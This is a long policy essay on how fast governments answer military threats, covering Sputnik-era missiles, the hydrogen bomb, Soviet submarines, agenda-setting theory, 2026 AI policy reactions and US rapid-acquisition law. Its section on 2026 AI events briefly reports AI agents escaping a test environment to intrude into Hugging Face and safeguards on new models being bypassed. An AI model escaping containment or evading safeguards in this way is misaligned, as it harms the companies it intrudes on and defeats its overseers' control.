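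Sputnik did little or nothing to speed up Atlas, the first American ICBM. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* (1960) records Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, telling the National Security Council in May 1960 that Atlas became a development programme in 1954 and took five and a half years to become operational, in 1959. The Air Force had been aiming for 1959 before Sputnik, and afterwards it mainly ordered more missiles. Some of the apparent acceleration of other programmes reversed recent cuts. Earlier in 1957, for example, the administration had lowered the priority of Titan, the backup to Atlas.

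**Polaris** gained much more time, but how much depends on which schedule one measures from. In 1955 the Navy joined the Army's programme to build Jupiter, a liquid-fuelled missile. According to FAS's *SLBM*, a history of the early submarine missiles, a submarine version was due to be ready for trials in January 1965. A solid-fuelled alternative would have weighed about 160,000 pounds, and a large submarine could have carried only four.

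In the summer of 1956, the physicist Edward Teller asked a Navy study group why it was designing a 1965 weapon with 1958 technology. He predicted that warheads would become far lighter, and designers cut the missile's weight to about 30,000 pounds. The Secretary of Defense approved Polaris that December, with the first missiles due in 1963. Teller's advice had already taken a year or two off the Navy's schedule without any crisis.

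After Sputnik, the Pentagon moved the date for the first Polaris missiles from 1963 to late 1960. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* counts this as three years saved. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* counts five, apparently because it measures from 1965, when the Navy had expected full capability. The Navy's comparison is fairer because both of its dates refer to the first missiles. The saving was between 25 and 37 months, depending on when in 1963 they would have arrived.

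Even that is too generous, because the Navy got its missile early partly by accepting a worse one. It had wanted a 1,500-nautical-mile range and a one-megaton warhead. Poole (2013) reports in *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968*, an official Pentagon history, that the first version had a range of slightly under 1,200 miles, carried about half the intended explosive yield, and was less than 50 percent reliable. The second version, which had the 1,500-mile range, entered service in June 1962. The shock got the Navy the range it had asked for between 6 and 18 months sooner.

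Of the three, **Minuteman** comes closest to being a weapon that Sputnik started, since the Pentagon approved it less than five months after the launch. But missile engineers had been studying large solid-fuel rockets since 1955, and a report circulated in July 1957 concluded that suitable engines could be ready by 1960. It's hard to say how much time Sputnik saved, because there was no approved schedule to compare with. One Air Force group had expected such a missile to be possible by 1964, which suggests a saving of up to two years. In early 1958, the Air Force forecast a first operational missile in June 1962, and it missed that date by only about four months.

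### What the speed cost

Polaris had unusually good management. Rear Admiral William Raborn, who ran the Navy's Special Projects Office, reported directly to the Secretary of the Navy and could recruit almost anyone he needed. He sometimes paid two companies to develop the same component, and Congress took up little of his staff's time with hearings.

The office became famous for PERT, a method of charting every task and finding the sequence in which any delay would hold up the whole project. Other Pentagon offices copied it. But Harvey Sapolsky, who wrote a study of the programme, thought the office often used PERT as a screen to keep outsiders away while its managers worked in more traditional ways. A ministry that copied the charts but lacked the office's authority probably wouldn't get the results it hoped for.

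The programme also took a lot of money from the rest of the Navy. In January 1958 Polaris received an emergency priority that let Raborn draw on the Navy's budgets for research, ordnance, shipbuilding and construction. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Polaris absorbed 97 percent of the growth in the Navy's basic budget between fiscal 1956 and 1961. The Navy cancelled two other missiles and a seaplane. Its active fleet fell from 967 ships in July 1957 to 812 three years later, although old age and rising repair costs also contributed.

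This precedent is encouraging for a rich state that can take money from other programmes, but less so for Russia, which would have a much smaller budget to draw on if its submarines became easy to find.

The technical compromises are more encouraging. The *George Washington* carried 16 missiles, and at the reliability Poole gives, fewer than half would have worked. That would still have been enough to destroy several Soviet cities, so the submarine could deter an attack long before its missiles met their specification. A defender in a hurry can therefore deploy a poor weapon and improve it later, but an attacker who needs near-perfect success can't.

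Minuteman shows the limits of doing this. The missile was supposed to be ready to launch from its silo at almost any moment, but its early guidance system ran for an average of only 600 hours before failing. Crews had to remove it every 25 days and calibrate a replacement. Fixing the guidance system took a second round of development and more than a dozen subcontractors.

Building the full force also took years after the first weapons entered service. Twenty Minuteman missiles were operational in December 1962, and the Air Force reached 1,000 launchers by 1967. The Navy had all 41 of its missile submarines in commission that year, almost a decade after Sputnik.

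### The missile gap

The whole effort responded to a threat that hardly existed. In December 1957, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union might have its first ten ICBMs by mid-1959 and 500 within another two or three years. In September 1961, after the first successful spy satellites, they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was probably lower.

The United States could watch Soviet missile tests but not Soviet factories. The CIA's Herbert Scoville told the Council in May 1960 that American eavesdropping had covered Soviet missile firings since about 1954. He reported that Moscow had fired 25 ICBMs, with five or six failures, but described the information on production and deployment as poor. Analysts had to guess how many missiles the Soviets were building from how many they could build.

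Sputnik was also a misleading sign of Soviet missile strength. Soviet engineers had designed their ICBM to carry the very heavy hydrogen bomb they tested in 1953, and they had already frozen the missile's design when they tested a smaller one in 1955. The huge rocket was excellent for launching heavy satellites but so awkward as a weapon that the Soviets deployed only a handful. American designers started later, when they knew that warheads could be small, so their rockets launched lighter satellites but were much better missiles.

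On 1 October 1957, three days before Sputnik's launch, the Air Force also started keeping some of its bombers ready to take off within minutes. It did this by keeping crews close to their aircraft, which required no new weapon. This was the most useful protection against a surprise attack, because the bombers were already the core of the American second strike and the main worry was that Soviet missiles would destroy them on the ground.

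An exaggerated threat can make a government move quickly, but a government that misunderstands a threat can build the wrong thing, as the United States did in response to Soviet missile defences a few years later. In 1961 the Navy hired Lockheed to help Polaris penetrate those defences, and between July 1963 and July 1964 the company finished kits of decoys, radar jammers and chaff (small fibres that reflect radar). It had designed them to defeat a system like the US Army's Nike-Zeus. But the Soviet system, which Moscow displayed in November 1964, used low-frequency radars that couldn't detect the decoys. Poole's history records that the jammers and chaff were also on the wrong frequencies, and the Navy had to start again.

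The more complete answer was Poseidon, a larger submarine missile that could send warheads to several targets and overwhelm the defences. The Pentagon ordered the Navy to define it in November 1963, President Johnson announced it in January 1965, and the first converted submarine went to sea with it in March 1971. The process took more than seven years, even though the Navy already had the submarines and was building on its experience with Polaris. In 1968 Senator Richard Russell cut the next year's submarine conversions from six to two because the missile was still unproven.

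### The bomb of August 1949

Eight years before Sputnik, the Soviet Union also surprised the United States by testing its first atomic bomb, in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely year. Five days after the test, an American weather aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the explosion.

Some senior officials did not accept, or did not want to accept, that the American nuclear monopoly was over until they had seen further intelligence, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. President Truman told the public about the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. On 31 January 1950, after a bitter argument among his scientific advisers, he ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

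Unlike Polaris, the hydrogen bomb had no sound design when Truman decided to build it. Physicists had been thinking about such a weapon since 1942, but their main idea didn't work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in early 1951, and the first full test followed on 1 November 1952, 33 months after Truman's decision. The hydrogen bomb is the best evidence that a government can respond quickly even when its engineers don't yet know how. However, the United States already had a nuclear weapons laboratory and the right people, many of whom had built the first atomic bomb.

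The device was also no use in a war, because it weighed more than 60 tons and needed a refrigeration plant to keep its fuel liquid. The Air Force did not get hydrogen bombs that its aircraft could carry until 1954. Truman did not fund the wider rearmament set out in the policy paper NSC-68 until the Korean War began.

The American response to Sputnik looks less remarkable because it built on the response to the Soviet atomic bomb. As late as 1953, the plans for the Atlas missile assumed a warhead like the Nagasaki bomb. Missiles were then so inaccurate that a bomb of that size would often have landed too far from its target to destroy it, and long-range missiles had the lowest priority. The hydrogen bomb, which the United States developed in response to the Soviet bomb, changed this because a missile carrying one could land miles from its target and still destroy it. By 1957 the United States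 had already spent several years turning hydrogen bombs into the missile warheads it needed to respond to Sputnik.

### Submarines that Moscow thought were hidden

In both American cases, Washington learned of the threat within days. The Soviet navy could not see the threat it faced and took far longer to respond.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy attributed this partly to technology and partly to geography. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and to reach the open ocean they had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines could sail straight out from either coast. The US Navy had laid listening devices on the seabed, and Soviet crews could not tell from the patrol itself that they had been heard.

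The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green reconstructed this contest in a 2015 article, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*. On their account, the Soviet submarines stayed trackable for years while Moscow was slow to adapt. Soviet leaders got an important clue that their submarines were too loud from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who began selling them secrets around the end of 1967. But to make the submarines quieter, the Soviet navy still had to redesign machinery, mount it so that it didn't shake the hull, and cut propellers more precisely. Its attack submarines only began to approach American quietness in the mid-1980s.

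The Soviet Union found a partial way around the problem sooner. In the early 1970s it introduced submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from waters close to home, so the submarines no longer had to pass the American listening devices. As with Polaris, engineers had already started on the quicker answer. The missile had been in development since the mid-1960s.

This window of vulnerability lasted for more than a decade, and the United States never attacked. The Soviet Union also had hundreds of missiles in silos, so sinking its submarines would not have disarmed it. A defender with only submarines, such as Britain, would have no land-based missiles to retaliate with if they were sunk.

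### The cases side by side

The time to decide starts when the government learns of the threat, and the time to field starts with the decision. The durations are approximate.

| Case | Time to notice | Time to decide | Time to field | Already in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, after Sputnik | Same day | None, as it already had top priority | 2 years from Sputnik | The missile, since 1954 |
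| Polaris, after Sputnik | Same day | 2 to 4 months | Just under 3 years | The missile, since 1956 |
| Minuteman, after Sputnik | Same day | Under 5 months | Just under 5 years | Studies of solid-fuel rockets, since 1955 |
| Hydrogen bomb, after the 1949 test | 5 days | 5 months | 33 months to a test, 4 years to a usable bomb | Theory since 1942, but no workable design |
| Poseidon, against Soviet missile defences | Unclear | 14 months from first order to announcement | 6 years | Polaris and its submarines |
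| Soviet answer to American tracking | Years | Unclear | Early 1970s for longer-range missiles, mid-1980s for quiet submarines | The longer-range missile, since the mid-1960s |

The Sputnik rows make the United States look faster than it was, because they measure its response from the satellite's launch. The Soviet missile effort began right after the Second World War, and by 1946 the Soviets had moved German rocket engineers to a site near Moscow. The window of vulnerability, as defined at the start, begins with the buildup. By that measure, the United States took about 13 years to field Atlas and 14 to field Polaris.

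Eisenhower complained at the May 1960 meeting that the country had virtually lost the years from 1945 to 1953. York defended the delay, saying that long-range missiles had seemed less urgent because the United States had bombers at bases near the Soviet Union in those years. That choice was reasonable, and a state with working submarines and silos could easily make a similar one.

The United States still got its missiles in time, because the Soviet force took even longer. Poole judges that the Americans had clearly won the first missile race by 1962.

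### Three to five years against two

A government that responded to a shock as quickly as the United States did in 1957 would need about three years to field something like Polaris and five for something like Minuteman. Either would be ready before a rival finished a buildup that still needed ten years. If the rival needed only two more years, the window would last one year with Polaris and three with Minuteman. Pimpale's attacker needs two to five years in total, so a defender who learned of the project halfway through would face a window even if it could respond in the three years Polaris took.

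Matching that speed would also be difficult. Engineers in 1957 had a missile design, a promising fuel and a lighter warhead on the way. They also had a suitable hull, since shipbuilders made the *George Washington* by cutting an unfinished attack submarine in two and adding a missile section. A state that learned tomorrow that its submarines had become detectable would be better placed to respond if it had already spent a few years developing new decoys or mobile launchers. If it had to start from nothing, it would have to hope for a breakthrough like the one on the hydrogen bomb in 1951.

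An AI breakthrough may also be harder to notice. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there will probably be no equivalent of the weather aircraft's filters for superintelligent AI, and people will probably be slow to accept that it exists. The same could be true of an AI system that finds submarines in recordings a navy already has. A year of argument over whether such a system was real would double the one-year window in the Polaris example.

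## Whether governments respond to gradual threats or only to sudden events

The American responses to Sputnik and to the Soviet atomic bomb each began with an event that officials could date. An AI-driven buildup may not include such an event. A rival's sensors could get slightly better every month without any single improvement forcing a cabinet to act.

A government that waits for a shock before acting has a longer reaction cycle. The defender in the invented example takes 8 years to respond. If its analysts notice the threat on time but its leaders do nothing for another three years, the response takes 11 years, and an attacker who needs 6 gets a window of 5 years instead of 2. Political scientists have studied such delays since the 1980s, mostly in domestic policy.

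### Policy windows, disasters and budget jumps

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the US federal government. Kingdon concluded that problems, proposed solutions and politics develop largely independently of one another. Major change becomes possible during the brief periods when all three come together, which he called *policy windows*. A plane crash can open a window, but so can an election or a law due for renewal. He found that a disaster rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. More often it strengthens a worry that people already had, and somebody still needs to have a proposal ready for policy to change.

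On this account, governments can still respond to a threat that grows quietly, but an election or a budget deadline may determine when. The response might come soon enough against an attacker who needs ten years to build up, but probably not against one who needs two.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a potential *focusing event* as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or suggestive of worse harm to come. It affects a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland compared news coverage and congressional testimony after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear plant accidents. Congress had argued about how to deal with oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and President Bush signed an oil-spill law in August 1990. Hurricanes did much less to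 change policy. Birkland attributed this to the lack of an organised group like the scientists and engineers who pushed for earthquake safety.

Many organised specialists work on nuclear weapons, so somebody would probably have a proposal ready after a shock. It might be the wrong proposal, since each armed service already has programmes it wants.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones traced decades of press coverage and congressional hearings on nuclear power, smoking and other issues in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Policies barely changed for years while a small circle of specialists controlled them, then changed quickly once outsiders became involved. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*, a term from evolutionary biology. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they looked at yearly changes in dozens of categories of US federal spending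 since 1947. They found more tiny changes and more huge ones, with fewer in between, than if officials had adjusted each budget steadily as information came in, which should have produced roughly a bell curve.

One explanation for slow responses to gradual threats is that leaders can attend to only a few problems at once, and that rules and vested interests make existing policy hard to change. On this account, the gap between a problem and the response grows until leaders can't ignore it, and then they make a large correction.

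Wars and recessions are sudden, so even a very attentive government's budget would sometimes jump. Jones and Baumgartner reply that budgets change more abruptly than election results or congressional hearings do, which suggests that institutions add delays of their own. Their argument is reasonably convincing, but the pattern can't be used to predict when the next jump will come. Jumps also don't always require a disaster. In their nuclear power case, the industry had already lost much of its political support before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

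If governments do act once a gap becomes too large, a faster threat should get a reaction sooner, but it can still leave the government further behind when its response is ready. Suppose a government acts when a threat has grown by 40 points, then takes 6 years to field a response. If the threat grows by 10 points a year, the government acts in year 4, and the threat has grown by 100 points when the response is ready. If AI makes the threat grow by 50 points a year, the government acts after about ten months, but the threat has grown by 340 points when the response is ready.

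### Rearmament before and after Korea

In April 1950, officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department gave President Truman a secret paper called NSC-68. It argued that the Soviet Union's growing strength, including its growing stockpile of atomic bombs, required a much larger American military. The danger was gradual, and NSC-68 predicted that it would become most serious around 1954. The paper did not include a cost, but estimates ran to about $50 billion a year, when the United States was spending about $13 billion on defence.

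Truman asked for more detail on the costs. In May he told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller. When North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June, the government had neither formally approved NSC-68 nor carried it out, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000).

Congress then increased military funding quickly. Before the invasion, it was preparing to give the military $13.5 billion for fiscal 1951, according to Time. By late September it had added $11.7 billion, and further additions brought the year's total to about $48 billion. Truman approved NSC-68's conclusions as policy on 30 September.

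Actual spending rose more slowly, because the government mostly paid as factories delivered. A budget message held by the Truman Library (1951) estimated defence spending at $19.4 billion in fiscal 1951 and $39.5 billion in fiscal 1952. The September money was meant to help buy 5,300 aircraft, but Senator Lyndon Johnson said price rises during the few weeks Congress spent on it had cut that number by 750, according to Time's *Background For War*.

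The case fits Kingdon's account closely, since the plan already existed when the war created an opportunity to adopt it. But Truman had held the paper for only about eleven weeks before the war, too short a time to tell whether he would eventually have funded some of it without the war. Part of the new money also paid for the fighting in Korea, though not all of it did. On 1 August, Truman asked Congress for $4 billion in military aid to other countries and cited the attack on Korea as the reason, in a letter held by the Truman Library (1950).

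A sudden event wasn't enough by itself. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 led to the hydrogen bomb but not to general rearmament. The invasion of South Korea revealed no new Soviet weapon, yet it led to funding for the whole programme. A state threatened by an AI buildup might likewise get funding for its decoys because of an unrelated crisis, if it had a plan ready.

### A buildup that Britain could count

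Britain's response to the German navy before 1914 is a better test, because that threat grew for more than a decade. In 1898 and 1900, Germany passed laws setting the size of its battle fleet. In October 1902, Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, warned the cabinet that Germany was building its fleet with a war against Britain in mind. The government announced a new North Sea base at Rosyth in March 1903, and from late 1904 the navy moved more of its battleships closer to home. Historians still disagree about how much of that move was a response to Germany and how much was meant to save money, but no clash with the German navy had forced the government to act.

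Germany's naval buildup was unusually easy for Britain to measure. Germany published its plans, and its shipyards took years to build each ship. Since 1889, Britain had also officially aimed to have as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, so ministers could check the fleet against that target every year when Parliament voted on the naval budget.

The large increase in British naval spending still came suddenly. The naval budget fell in the years after 1904, then rose from about £32 million in 1908–9 to more than £51 million in 1914–15. The turning point came in early 1909, when naval leaders feared that Germany was secretly building ships faster than its published timetable. They asked for six dreadnoughts, the newest type of big-gun warship. Ministers who worried about the cost offered four, and the government ended up ordering eight. Germany turned out to have been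 building more slowly than the navy had feared.

So Britain took cheap steps, such as moving ships, without needing a shock, but most of its extra spending came only after a scare. Even projects that were decided on early took a long time to build. The dockyard at Rosyth, for example, did not open until 1916, in the middle of the war.

### What would be visible in an AI buildup

Some parts of an AI buildup would be as easy to count as battleships. Other governments could track the launches of Pimpale's orbital interceptors, for instance. A successful test against a long-range missile would probably be a focusing event, since it would be sudden and hard to hide.

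Targeting software that improves slightly with each update, or a weapons laboratory that gets through more designs each year, would give rivals nothing to count and no specific event to react to. The same problem makes it hard for rivals considering sabotage to choose a red line.

Unlike a hurricane, an attacker can avoid causing a shock. It could spread launches over several years, describe the satellites as commercial, and delay any dramatic test. However, a state that wants to exploit its advantage in a crisis has to reveal it to its rival. That would shock the rival into responding, but only after the attacker was prepared. In the invented example, the defender would save only the year it normally spends noticing the threat, leaving a 7-year window.

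A discovery by spies wouldn't meet Birkland's definition, because the public wouldn't learn of it. It can still prompt a quick order from the head of government, as Israel's secret photographs of the Syrian reactor did. But a legislature is less likely to approve billions in spending when most of its members don't know why the money is needed.

A defender could copy the British method and decide in advance what result would trigger spending. For software, it would have to produce its own measurements. A navy could regularly use the best available AI to search for its own submarines, and agree to fund countermeasures if the searches reached a certain success rate. The US Navy has long studied how an enemy might find its missile submarines, so the idea has some precedent. The method would work badly for a country far behind in AI, because its tests would understate how easily a rival could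 find its submarines.

### Reactions to the AI events of 2026

Several AI events in 2026 were sudden enough to test how quickly governments react. Governments were responding to product launches, security incidents and a spying scandal, not to a rival's military buildup, so their reactions are only indirect evidence of how a nuclear state would respond to a threat to its arsenal.

The waits in the table show how much time passed. They don't prove that the earlier event caused the later action.

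| Date | Government action | Time since the event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US executive order on advanced models | About 2 months after Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview | Voluntary for developers, binding on federal agencies |
| 12 June | Export-control letter to Anthropic | 3 days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding |
| 23 July | Two AI bills public in the House | 2 days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face | None unless Congress passes them |
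| 25 September | US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | 66 days after the same disclosure | Agreement to set them up |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | 70 days | Voluntary |
| 30 September | Senate subcommittee hearing | 71 days | None |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force | 75 days | Report due in 120 days |
| 16 November | Rule on AI chips in overseas data centres | 18 days after a spying story about Nvidia's chief executive | Binding |
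| 23 November | Export restrictions on seven Asian companies | 25 days after the same story | Binding |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April, was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Federal officials increasingly cited it as evidence that cyber threats were changing quickly, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models*. President Trump postponed signing an order on 21 May, the day he was due to sign it, partly because he didn't want to weaken the American position against China, as ARY News' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) reports. The version he signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other organisations. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive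 Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that it sets cybersecurity deadlines for federal agencies, most of them 30 days away.

Ten days later, the same administration took a much stronger step when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own employees, access to its new models. This reportedly followed a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department relied on export laws that let it impose such a requirement by writing to a single company, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains. It had never before used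 these laws to control access to an AI model. Two weeks later, the department exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5.

Members of Congress made proposals soon after the July intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, they had proposed a bill on emergency shutdowns of AI models and another, the FRONTIER Act, that would require audits and transparency reports. But *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act came out of a broader proposal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the act's two sponsors already had a draft in early June, so the proposal, like NSC-68, predated the shock.

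Unlike NSC-68, the bill has not been adopted. One sponsor published an outline of changes on 19 November but not the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). As of 2 December, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Elections may provide the next opportunity. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

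The White House reacted more slowly to the intrusion. By 10 August, it had said very little in public about the escaped agents, according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. On 29 September, it signed a one-page accord with six companies that commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The task force announced five days later will consider whether companies should have to report security breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force's report is due around the start of February 2027, more than six months after OpenAI's disclosure.

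Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel during a state visit by Xi Jinping, so the timing may owe more to the visit than to the intrusion. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an agreement to establish a channel, not one that is already working. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the reaction most closely related to nuclear stability, but so far it is only a statement.

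The November chip measures come closest to being a response to a rival's growing strength. On 29 October, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, a data-centre company already accused of helping restricted chips reach China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened the rules that had let Chinese developers rent such chips abroad, and a week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. Lau and colleagues say the scandal intensified scrutiny of chip exports, but this does not show that it caused the rule change. Within a day, China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

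The executive branch took all the binding measures in the table using powers it already had, and none was an appropriation. A threatened state would need an appropriation to buy new launchers, though it might not have to wait as long as the FRONTIER Act has. Regulating American companies probably divides American politicians more than protecting the nuclear arsenal would. In 1950, Congress appropriated the first money for the Korean War in about three months.

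## Emergency powers and fast-track acquisition

A defence ministry that gets its money as quickly as the Pentagon did in 1950 still has to write requirements, choose suppliers, sign contracts and test the equipment. Many ministries have *fast-track pathways*, legal routes that skip or shorten some of these steps in an emergency. The United States has used its pathways to put thousands of armoured vehicles into a war zone within about a year of the first contracts. They have helped much less with equipment that engineers still had to invent, which is a problem for a state that needs new nuclear forces.

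### The American routes

A programme can use several of these at once.

| Route | Legal basis | Who can start it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent needs and rapid acquisition authority | Title 10 of the US Code, section 3601 | Commanders ask, and the defense secretary can invoke emergency powers | 2 to 24 months to field |
| Middle tier | Title 10, section 3602 | The armed services' acquisition chiefs | 2 to 5 years |
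| Other transaction agreements | Title 10, sections 4021 and 4022 | Authorised contracting offices, with senior approval for large awards | No general limit |
| Defense Production Act | A 1950 law that Congress periodically renews | The president, who has delegated most of the powers | No general limit |
| Reprogramming | Annual appropriations laws | The Pentagon, with congressional approval for larger sums | Depends on the money moved |
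| Supplementary appropriation | A new law each time | The president asks and Congress votes | Set by each law |

**Urgent needs** requests come from commanders who say their troops lack something important. Congress created the modern form of rapid acquisition authority in 2004, for cases where soldiers had died and delay would lead to more deaths. The House committee report, reproduced by the contracting website Wifcon, described it as a "quick start" bridge to the ordinary process. A rival's improving submarine sensors cause no deaths in peacetime, so the original trigger would not have covered them. The current U.S. Code also covers a "vital national security interest", which would probably include them.

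The secretary can then pay for the equipment with any money available to the department, after making a written finding that this is necessary, according to the text on FindLaw. But the equipment must not need substantial development, and the U.S. Code's *Rapid Acquisition Procedures* also require proven, available technology. In December 2023 Congress made a small exception that lets the head of a military department, with the secretary's approval, start up to a year of urgent development work in response to an emerging threat. Such work across the Pentagon can cost no more than $100 million a year, which might buy some prototype decoys but not a new missile.

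Fast-track acquisition has worked well for simple equipment. In 2012, GAO found that 26 of 30 urgent projects had met or expected to meet the two-year goal, although more than half had fallen behind their own schedules. GAO counted from the date officials accepted a request as valid, so these figures leave out any wait before then. A 2010 GAO review found that funding problems were the main cause of delay in 11 of 23 cases, partly because nobody had primary responsibility for using the emergency authority.

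**The middle tier** is for larger projects. The U.S. Code's *Middle tier of acquisition for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding* covers projects that should take two to five years. A project can either build a working prototype or put a proven design into production.

The middle-tier pathway has a much weaker record. GAO found in July that 18 of 40 programmes had entered it with several immature technologies. Of the four programmes that entered to field a proven design, only one has fully moved into production. The Army did not identify the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle until seven years after the programme joined the pathway. New engines for the B-52, which carries nuclear cruise missiles, will take 14 years from the start of the middle-tier project to first service. The F-15EX fighter reached full-rate production within five years, but it was an updated version of an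 aircraft already in service. GAO sees growing evidence that the pathway does not deliver usable equipment faster.

**Other transaction agreements** are contracts exempt from most federal procurement rules. If a company wins a prototype agreement competitively and the prototype works, the Pentagon can usually order production without another competition. Losing bidders also have fewer ways to protest, though the B-21's history suggests that fewer protests would save little time on a large programme. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, aims to sign such agreements in 60 to 90 days. It is hard to say whether troops get equipment sooner as a result. GAO reported in September 2025 that the Pentagon needed better contracting data to assess how effective the agreements were.

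The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other customers and pay for extra production capacity. The highest priority rating, DX, helped makers of mine-resistant vehicles get scarce materials, according to GAO's testimony to Congress, *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan, 2009). But a rating only determines which orders are filled first. It can't produce trained welders, and it helps less when several urgent programmes have the same rating.

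**Reprogramming and supplementary appropriations** provide the money. Reprogramming moves funds that Congress has already approved from one purpose to another. It can spare a new project a two-year wait for a place in the budget, but only if another account has surplus money. A supplementary appropriation adds new money. The mine-resistant vehicles cost about $22.7 billion, mostly from supplementary appropriations, and Sullivan doubted that other programmes could count on such funding.

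### Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq

Mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs, have V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts from below. On 17 February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 of them.

The Marine Corps decided that June to replace its Humvees in Iraq with better-armoured ones already in production. In August, its requirements staff stopped working on the MRAP request and never put it before the council that could have approved it, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008). The armoured Humvees still had flat bottoms and did not adequately protect Marines from bombs buried in the road. The Inspector General found that the Pentagon had known about the threat, and about vehicles that could withstand it, before the fighting in Iraq began.

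Commanders in western Iraq asked again for MRAPs in May and July 2006. The Marines signed a first contract in November, 21 months after the original request, and the first vehicles arrived three months later. On 2 May 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's top acquisition priority. Hicks and Sherman's *Move Fast and Scale* quotes his memoir, in which he recalled that no senior official had supported his crash programme.

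The first units were ready in October 2007, about 33 months after the first request but only five after Gates's decision. Manufacturers had built 6,935 vehicles by March 2008 and 16,204 by July 2009. The Pentagon bought from several companies at once and ordered thousands of vehicles before it had finished testing them. Some manufacturers bought steel before they had orders. The vehicles later needed modifications, and they handled badly off-road.

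Almost two-thirds of the 33 months passed before there was a contract, and faster factories would have done little to shorten that part of the delay. A threatened nuclear state could lose time the same way if its officials preferred a countermeasure already in production to the one that would work.

### Replicator's missing thousands

The Pentagon tried to move at a similar speed in peacetime. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, which was to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems, such as drones, within 18 to 24 months. It would cost about $1 billion over two years.

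Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, describe how Replicator officials picked systems that the armed services were already developing, rather than starting a new programme with its own budget, and ran the approval steps in parallel. Validating a need and choosing equipment to meet it normally takes one to two years, but Hicks approved the first systems in December 2023. The first deliveries came in May 2024, about nine months after the announcement.

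Funding was harder to secure. Senate appropriators had warned in July 2023 that blanket permission to start programmes mid-year would undermine Congress's power over spending, although they said they approved most individual requests. The fiscal 2024 appropriation eventually included more than $200 million for Replicator, but its late passage and the full-year stopgap that followed disrupted the funding plans. DIU also turned out to lack the authority to classify information, so another office had to write the security rules, which caused a further delay.

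According to DefenseScoop (2025), DIU's former Replicator director said his team had helped deliver "hundreds of drones" by the time he left in summer 2025, with "thousands more on contract". The exact number is classified, but The Washington Times (2025) also concluded that Replicator had fielded hundreds by its August deadline. Responsible Statecraft cites the same finding by the Congressional Research Service and reports persistent technical problems. Hicks and Sherman, who have an obvious interest in the programme's reputation, say they don't know whether it met the target.

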